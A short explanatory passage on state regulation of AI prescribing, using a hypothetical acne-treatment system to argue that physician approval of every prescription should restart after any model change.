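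A state that lets AI do a doctor's work could also attach conditions. Suppose a state allowed an AI system to prescribe acne treatments, with a physician approving every prescription for the first 100 patients and checking only a weekly sample after that. If the model were replaced after the 100th patient, the new model's first prescriptions could reach patients without a physician checking them. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a physician to approve every prescription for another 100 patients after any change that might affect what the system prescribes.
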